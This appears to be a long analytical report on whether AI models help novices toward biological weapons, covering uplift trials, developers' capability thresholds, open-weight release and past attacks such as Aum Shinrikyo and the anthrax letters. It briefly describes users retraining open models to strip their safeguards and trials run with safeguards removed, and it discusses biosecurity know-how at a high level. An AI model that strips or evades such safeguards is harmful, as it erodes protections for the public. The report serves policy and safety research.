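SecureBio doubts that inexperience is much of an obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience and argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational lab skills. If they are right, it is unwise to rely on attackers being unskilled. But their claim also gives the sceptics some support, because if foundational skills are enough, a great many people have had them for decades, and something other than a lack of skill must explain why there have been so few attacks.

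### Whether the newly skilled would attack

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use a model to kill may not want to do it with biological weapons. These weapons may infect the attacker, don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and are hard to aim at particular people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. Lewis makes some of the same points.

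David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He answered that most people don't want to do it: "They're busy." In the same article, Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that having the skills to use a bioweapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use one. The United States trains many biologists, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

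This record is good evidence that trained biologists are peaceful, but it is much weaker evidence about everyone else. Amodei's argument is about people without that training, and he himself predicts that people with the skill will rarely attack.

The point about patience is a stronger objection. Amodei answers it by pointing to ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who prepared for a long time. But a group that patient could also recruit a biologist or send a member to university. So AI would make the greatest difference to people willing to spend months on an attack but not years. There are surely some, though they must be fewer than either the disturbed loners or the people with a science degree.

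Amodei also notes that methods of mass murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no change in technology explains the shift. Biological attacks may therefore never catch on, but one notorious success could also bring imitators. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up to a serious one over a few years and across millions of people. He considers the hope that no one will have both the motive and the ability a "very flimsy protection".

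### Rare disasters and average losses

In the risk formula Benthall uses, one very large harm can outweigh many small ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ordinary poisonings and bombings kill 100 people a year, and that an epidemic attack that would kill 5 million has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The epidemic accounts for 5,000 expected deaths a year, 50 times as many as the ordinary attacks, even though it kills nobody in almost every year. On this view, a government that sets its priorities by last year's casualties will neglect most of the danger.

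Sceptics answer that this reasoning can justify almost anything, since one can always imagine a disaster big enough to outweigh its improbability. Amodei comes close to inviting this objection when he discusses mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades and could be extremely dangerous. Amodei worries that an AI far stronger than today's might speed up their creation. He argues that such risks deserve attention because the consequences would be so large, even if they seem unlikely, but a sceptic can reasonably ask how unlikely they are.

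Heavy rules may also cause very large losses. If they delayed an AI system that would have helped produce a vaccine, many people could die needlessly in the next natural pandemic. Amodei gives this some weight. He wants rules to impose the least burden necessary, and he rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake. He also says that much stronger measures would need better evidence of imminent danger than existed when he wrote. His policy therefore depends less on the size of the worst case than his warnings might suggest.

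### Duties for the attacker, few for the supplier

The legal half of this case is mostly about timing. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment take a lot of organisation, so Amodei expects much of the damage to occur before any response could work. He worries less about cyberattacks because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. If he is right about biology, a law enforced only after the release comes too late for most of the victims, however harsh it is. Whether the threat of punishment would deter the attacker is a separate dispute.

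A company that could refuse to help the attacker has weaker duties. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and in some of its models they account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Amodei says that some but not all competitors do the same, and that nothing requires any company to continue. A firm that drops the protection saves money, while the public bears most of the added danger. Economists call this an externality, and it is a standard argument for regulation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) similarly argues that under voluntary standards, AI and DNA synthesis companies that invest in safety pay for it while others "go scot-free".

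In the same document, Hopkins and colleagues say that developers would probably face significant liability under the ordinary law of negligence, defective products and public nuisance if someone built a weapon with their models' help. They also propose a certification scheme that would help protect careful companies from such claims. A sceptic can therefore reply that existing law already applies to developers. But the threat of a lawsuit can prevent an attack only if it makes the company more careful in advance, and that threat is weaker for a firm that has few assets or expects nobody to trace the attack back to its model.

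Sceptics can also point out that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 even though no federal law required it. This shows that voluntary action is possible, but not that it would last through a price war, and it is no evidence about firms that never adopted the safeguards.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can repair or withdraw the model, but it can't do this once the weights are open. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, websites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but determined people can keep or find others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from the website Hugging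 Face. The paper adds that users have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional", because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. That is a reason to preserve the choice while nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Ball argues that regulation is hard to undo, but open release is harder to undo, since a legislature can at least repeal a law.

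Sceptics can fairly reply that delay has drawbacks too, since open models let outsiders check developers' claims, let hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines, and spread power beyond a few firms. Tse and colleagues also point out that running and altering the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so mainly well-resourced attackers could misuse frontier open models; Amodei's loner is not one of them. But Tse and colleagues warn that one skilled person can strip a model of its safeguards and pass the result to many others. The loner would then only need someone to run the altered model for him.

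One reply, based on marginal risk, is that a new open model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this may be true of each release even as the small increases add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raised the danger by 20 percent, it would end up about six times as high as at the start. The report estimates that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) describes an even smaller gap on one test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, where gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in August 2025. Such a small gap makes open release matter more, but it also means that a rule for closed models alone would soon lose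 much of its effect.

Technical research offers a partial answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous biological text from a model's training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this made the model more than ten times as resistant to later retraining on that material as standard methods applied after training did. OpenAI reported that versions of gpt-oss it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high risk. These results weaken the case against *all* open release, but they do not make a release reversible, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* holds that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards.

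Specialised biological AI tools are harder to control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse and found that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Rules that cover only chatbot makers would not apply to these tools.

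### Who holds this view, and how firmly

People on this side differ widely in confidence. RAND's commentary on weapons of mass destruction states flatly that the barriers to engineering a pandemic "have been lowered". SecureBio's scientists are nearly as firm about laboratory skill. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, issued a statement in London. According to the summary in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the statement said that misuse requires less expertise as AI gets better at tasks such as designing pathogens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which claimed broad expert agreement in 2023, is also among the more confident.

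The Johns Hopkins center is more careful. It refers to *future* models that are "potentially capable" of enabling non-experts, and advises against rules that try to eliminate every risk. Doni Bloomfield, a Fordham law professor who has written on the subject with colleagues from the center, told Fordham Now that chatbots without adequate safeguards "may eventually" help non-experts make infectious agents. He also stressed that some states and several well-funded terrorist groups have failed to make biological weapons.

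The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position, and quoting only the half that suits one side would misrepresent it. It accepts that AI systems can lower the expertise barrier by combining scattered information and tailoring it to the user. But it finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much they raise the overall risk, because equipment and regulated materials are hard to get and complex procedures are hard to carry out. According to the report, it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the danger. The report also notes that developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that AI systems would seriously help novices, which is a weaker claim than having found such help.

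Some experts who share the worry think the danger is that AI could amplify existing expertise. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing the *Guardian*, quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI could help trained researchers find changes that make pathogens more dangerous. That concern does not depend on the argument about skill and intent, and safeguards against beginners would do little about a state laboratory. However, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from its Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists think present measures are sufficient.

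Some details support the charges of advertising and regulatory capture. Quartz describes Amodei's essay as partly a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the one company that worries publicly, and notes that Anthropic updated its chatbot the day the essay appeared. Anthropic also has a more concrete interest, because it already pays for its classifiers, and a law requiring them would cost it little and its less careful competitors more. Restrictions on open weights would also help companies that sell access to closed models. The institutes have a smaller stake, since SecureBio evaluates models for biological risk and compulsory testing would create more of that work.

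However, one of the clearest statements that open release is irreversible comes from a company with an interest in open release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights, worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on the framework by Tse and colleagues. The framework says that tests before an open release should trigger action at a lower level of danger than they would for a closed model. It does not ask for a ban, which would hurt Z.AI's business.

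## How much AI models help novices: the experiments

Amodei estimated that models were doubling or tripling an attacker's chance of success, while sceptics reply that a model adds little to a search engine. Both are claims about novice uplift, or how much a model helps a beginner, and researchers can test them with an uplift trial. They randomly divide people into two groups, give both groups the internet but only one of them an AI model, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. A cheaper method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself and that human experts answer for comparison. This measures the model's own ability, but not what a beginner can do with its help. Since 2025, benchmark results have been much more alarming than those of the best laboratory trial.

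### Planning an attack on paper

Two of the findings that ITIF quoted in 2024 came from planning exercises that involved no laboratory work. RAND had 36 people, some with relevant expertise, draw up plans for a biological attack. Some used one of two language models and others used only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. Plans made with one model scored slightly below the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly above. The models still had their safeguards, and participants complained of refusals, so RAND measured the help an ordinary user could get, which may be less than the models could have given without them.

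OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also got a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI was testing its own product and reported the results itself.

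A result that is not statistically significant could easily have arisen by chance even if the model made no difference. It doesn't show that the model made no difference, and with about 25 people in each group, only a large gain would have been significant. Sceptics could still fairly say in early 2024 that nobody had shown GPT-4 to be much help in planning an attack. The experts' larger gain, if real, also counts against the fear that AI helps beginners most.

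### Models against experts

o3 outscored nearly all virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question comes with a list of statements, and a correct answer must pick out every true one and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use anything except language models and colleagues, and averaged 22 percent. o3's advantage held even on questions within their own specialities.

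*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models acting as agents on longer tasks that combine biology with programming. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which successfully assembled DNA. The scores leave out tasks that a model refused, so they measure ability rather than what a user would get from a model with its safeguards on.

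Experts write benchmark questions in technical language that a novice could not write. A novice also might not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. High scores on these tests were therefore a good reason to run a laboratory trial, but no one could predict its result from them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Earlier hands-on studies had been brief or had at most ten participants. In one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a human protein. Those who had an AI model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

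None of Active Site's recruits had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were closer to beginning science students than to the general public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous answers switched off. Both groups had a four-hour lesson in using language models beforehand.

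The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The five tasks stood in for stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless material. Three (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure of success. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

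Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The table shows the number of people who succeeded at each task, calculated from the published rates and ratios.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
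| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, since chance alone would produce a gap this large in the AI group's favour about 6 percent of the time. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without, which is a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one may be significant by chance.

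Models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to get the right ones.

### What the laboratory trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group, or about 14 and 31 people, would complete the core sequence. Because just five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did, the trial could detect only a very large effect.

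If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the AI group would have had nine or ten finishers on average instead of five. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. If AI had tripled the odds, giving about 13 finishers, the chance of detecting it would have been 73 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result for the core sequence is compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

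To get a more precise answer, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 percent. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less trustworthy than a test planned in advance, though three alternative versions gave broadly similar results.

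The same model directly estimated the ratio for completing the core sequence with AI as 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of completing it. Amodei's doubling falls within these ranges but his tripling does not, though he was speaking of several areas, not laboratory work in particular.

The people with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, although the trial can't show that anyone would.

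Real attackers would face some difficulties that the participants didn't. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified the DNA task, and let people do the tasks separately. But an attacker could work evenings, ask a friend for help, or take a year. These differences make it hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates what a determined person could do.

In the internet group, which had no AI, 42 of 76 beginners learned to grow human cells, a task that experts had thought depended heavily on tacit knowledge. Five completed the whole core sequence. This gives some support to SecureBio's scientists, who think inexperience is a weak barrier. It also supports the sceptics' point that much of what a novice needs was already online. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

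### Biology at a desk

Zhang and colleagues published a trial in the same month with a much more striking result. Most of them work at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical training and programming experience but little biology, did longer tasks, usually one each. Those with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

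According to the paper's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and a little over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the 4.16 figure as a ratio of accuracy. The effect is large on either measure, but even with AI the novices got most questions wrong.

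On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts scored 22 percent. Novices with AI also outscored experts on a test about human pathogens, 41 percent to 31, but scored lower on one about molecular biology, 25 percent to 33. They did better than experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison probably favors the novices, because they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while experts had at most half an hour per question.

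AI gave no advantage on one task, a long virology design problem for which the researchers had given every participant the scientific paper describing the relevant method. Novices scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it, which is no real difference. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting information already put together and having to search for the pieces. If models help largely by finding and combining sources, it makes sense that the advantage disappeared once everyone had the main source. But some model refusals and a mistake in the instructions to participants also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

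The study used models with their normal safeguards, and the researchers report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. The safeguards may have failed less often than this, because people may not mention a difficulty and many of the questions were ordinary test questions. The result is also weak evidence about safeguards that developers have added since.

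### Why the results differ

Most of the difference probably comes from the physical work, since a model can answer a question on a screen but can't hold a pipette, keep a sample clean or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. The guidance may well be accurate, but a beginner might not be able to follow it, and Hong and colleagues found that their participants struggled even with harmless material. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be eroding both specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge as barriers. Their results support the claim about expertise, but a trial done entirely on computers can't establish the claim about tacit knowledge, and they acknowledge that laboratory work remains an open question.

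The two teams also measured success differently. Hong and colleagues counted a person as successful only if they completed all three core tasks, while Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each answer. Requiring people to finish everything can hide real improvement. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance at each of three independent tasks from 30 to 40 percent. The chance of completing all three would more than double, from 2.7 to 6.4 percent. But in a trial of this size, that would mean about two finishers without AI and five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

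Both teams used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models explains almost none of the gap. Active Site's participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Age matters much more when applying either result to the models of October 2026, which are more than a year newer.

How well people used the models is harder to assess. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although models can examine photographs of failed experiments. This suggests that more skilled users would have gained more. But the people who used the models most, or uploaded the most pictures, did no better at growing cells. The AI group became less confident that the models were helping them between weeks two and eight, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

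On written tests, models working alone often beat novices working with them. On the molecular biology test, a model by itself scored 49 percent, almost twice as much as the assisted novices. The novices were also overconfident: when those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. In a laboratory, such misplaced certainty can waste a week. Beginners who can't tell good advice from bad will lose some of the benefit of a model's help, but this loss should shrink as models make fewer mistakes or as people learn to use them better.

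Neither side can fairly cite one of these studies without the other. AI models from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' performance on biology problems at a computer, and probably helped them modestly in the laboratory. On this evidence, it is very unlikely that the models' help in the laboratory would turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it could still double their chances of success.

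### What forecasters made of it

Before Active Site's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12 percent success rate without AI and 27 percent with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent. Virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent, although the ratio between their two figures, about 1.3, is close to the pooled analysis's later estimate. They seem to have overestimated beginners' skill more than AI's effect, but only 17 virologists took part.

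The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7 percent, so they thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. This makes sense if beginners account for only part of the risk, which also includes laboratory accidents, and if skill is only one of the obstacles to an attack. These estimates are opinions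 from forecasters who had just been badly wrong about the actual trial, but they suggest that informed people would consider a large uplift in the laboratory important.

### Developers' own trials

Developers test their models before release and publish much of what the public knows about the newest ones. They choose the task, the participants and how much detail to disclose, so their results need more caution than those of independent researchers. The other studies are not all fully independent either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund Active Site's trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

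In 2025 Anthropic tested how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group used basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten members, who had up to two days to write a plan, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial a year earlier. Meta has said it tested novices with its Llama 4 model, but it published no figures.

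With groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the result. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable, and say it contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that even the best plan in its tests contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

Anthropic's later trials involved trained biologists. The system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology trial and tests carried out with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the virology trial, people with doctorates scored about twice as high with the model as with the internet alone. In 2026 the company tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists who planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. Those with the model averaged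 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

These trials suggest that AI now helps experts considerably with planning, which matters because the argument about novices leaves out the danger from trained people. But no one has published a comparable trial of experts in a laboratory, so the evidence about experts relies even more on written exercises than the evidence about novices does.

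### What developers have concluded

Each developer sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which its models were approaching in April 2025, applies to a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known threat. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this area. The company called this a precaution and said it did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

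Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, and released it with those protections in place. Both companies thus assumed a risk unless they could rule it out. This is sensible when a mistake could do great harm, but it means that their classifications reflect decisions about precautions as well as measurements.

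Anthropic has since split its chemical and biological threshold in two. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to create a novel weapon.

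Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 one, and it did the same for Mythos 5.1. The CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on a few experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the decision before release.

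All of these determinations are self-reported. They are also hard to compare with Active Site's result, because CB-1 covers planning and acquisition as well as laboratory work, and the models are newer. A sceptic can fairly object that no published experiment shows a beginner making anything dangerous with a CB-1 model's help. No ethical experiment could show that directly, but one using harmless substitutes could come much closer than a written plan does.

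### The missing trial

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that 7 percent of an AI group would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. The forecasters had already lowered their expectations after seeing the first trial's result, and Parry and colleagues wonder whether AI will again improve faster than forecast, as it has on benchmarks.

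The delay has practical causes. One of the trial's senior authors writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark, so he thinks the main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such studies. He proposes running a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, and using benchmarks in between.

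His proposal covers only releases that a developer can largely reverse, for which a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. For open-weight models, evidence gathered on METR's schedule would arrive too late unless the developer waited for the trial before publishing the weights.

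## From instructions to a working weapon: past attacks and practical obstacles

Active Site gave its volunteers a laboratory and materials, and their work stopped well short of anything dangerous. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials himself, keep them secret, and then turn what he made into something that harms people. Better information would help him only if a lack of information is what is stopping him. People debating this often cite three past attacks, whose perpetrators differed widely in money, skill and success.

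### Three attacks

In September and October 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella to keep local people from voting in a county election. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) reported 751 cases, most of them linked to ten restaurants. No one died. According to Oxford University Press (2009), probably no more than a dozen leaders fully knew of the poisonings, which were arguably less bioterrorism than a crude attempt to fix one election. George Washington University reports that the two leaders of the attack each served 29 months in prison.

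The commune had a small medical laboratory, and one of the main planners was a nurse practitioner. The group already had the equipment and expertise it needed, so a chatbot would have added little. The case shows that amateurs can make hundreds of people ill, but it is poor evidence about mass killing, because salmonella rarely kills people who get treatment.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had far more ambition and money. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1993, but apparently harmed nobody. Its chemical attacks with the nerve agent sarin, however, killed 20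 people and made thousands ill in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that included interviews with former leaders. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his explanation of the difference, which is that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." The cult's biologist knew viruses but was trying to work with bacteria. If Danzig is right, the sceptics' argument about practical skill is much less reassuring about chemical weapons, because trained people can rely more on instructions to make them.

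Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same study, thinks the biological programme had several independent reasons to fail. The cult probably never obtained a potent agent, and even if it had, it would probably have failed at production or release. He also thinks the cult's bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, so a more competent group might do better. Its leaders hindered the programme by exaggerating their progress to please the guru, Shoko Asahara, and by shelving the work several times for fear of the police. A good AI model might have told them that their product was useless, but it could not have made them tell Asahara.

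The third attacker, if investigators identified the right man, needed no instructions. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher, had acted alone. Its investigators had matched the material to a batch he created and maintained, according to the official summary quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal (2010). No court tested the case. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to indict him, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. He had denied involvement, and his family and some friends still insisted he was innocent.

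Sceptics can argue from this case that the deadliest biological attack in modern American history required a specialist with access to a government laboratory. Proponents of new rules can reply that it shows what Amodei fears, a rare person with both the skill and the motive. But a model that spread the skill would not have given people access to the laboratory.

### How little the cases can show

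Bleek counts Aum's programme and the anthrax letters as the only known non-state efforts to make and spread weapons of this kind. Neither killed on a large scale, but two cases can't support much of a conclusion. Even if each effort had a one-in-three chance of causing mass death, a very high risk, two in a row would fall short 44 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3). CNAS (2011) notes that Danzig and his co-authors compared the danger from extremist groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

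The known cases may also understate how often attempts fail, because everyone would hear about an attack that killed thousands, while a group that gave up after a month would probably leave no trace. Forecasts of an attack have also done badly. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that in 2008 an official US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred.

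### Skill that resists writing down

State programmes provide more evidence than terrorists do, because they employed many people for decades and some of them later talked. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, the leading scholarly source for the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, she says that leading virologists recruited by a Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with specialists from another institute training them. American veterans told her it had taken them about two decades. She also says that expertise with one agent barely carries over to another, so a group that fails and switches agents starts again from almost nothing.

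Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example of the limits of written instructions comes from *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She recounts how the Soviet Union sent detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce the weapon. Although the factory's staff were professionals with full instructions and the backing of a superpower, they could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments.

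She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to a person, who may not know he has it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work. She argues that no individual can have all of it, and that a covert group has particular trouble building it up because secrecy stops people from learning from each other. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, had already found the same problems with management and secrecy in Aum Shinrikyo and South Africa's former programme.

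She thinks AI changes little, because a beginner can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and even perfect advice doesn't give them the skill to carry it out. The laboratory trial of novices gives her argument some support. On the DNA task, the AI group often got wrong answers and did no better than the group without AI.

Kathleen Vogel, now at Arizona State University, reached a similar conclusion by studying the people who assess threats. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (Vogel, 2013) examines cases including the Soviet anthrax programme and the mobile weapons laboratories that American intelligence wrongly attributed to Iraq. According to Patel's summary of Vogel's talk on the book, analysts focus on written knowledge and forget the rest. In later writing, Vogel accepts that AI can be a concern for weapons development but says "that possibility remains distant".

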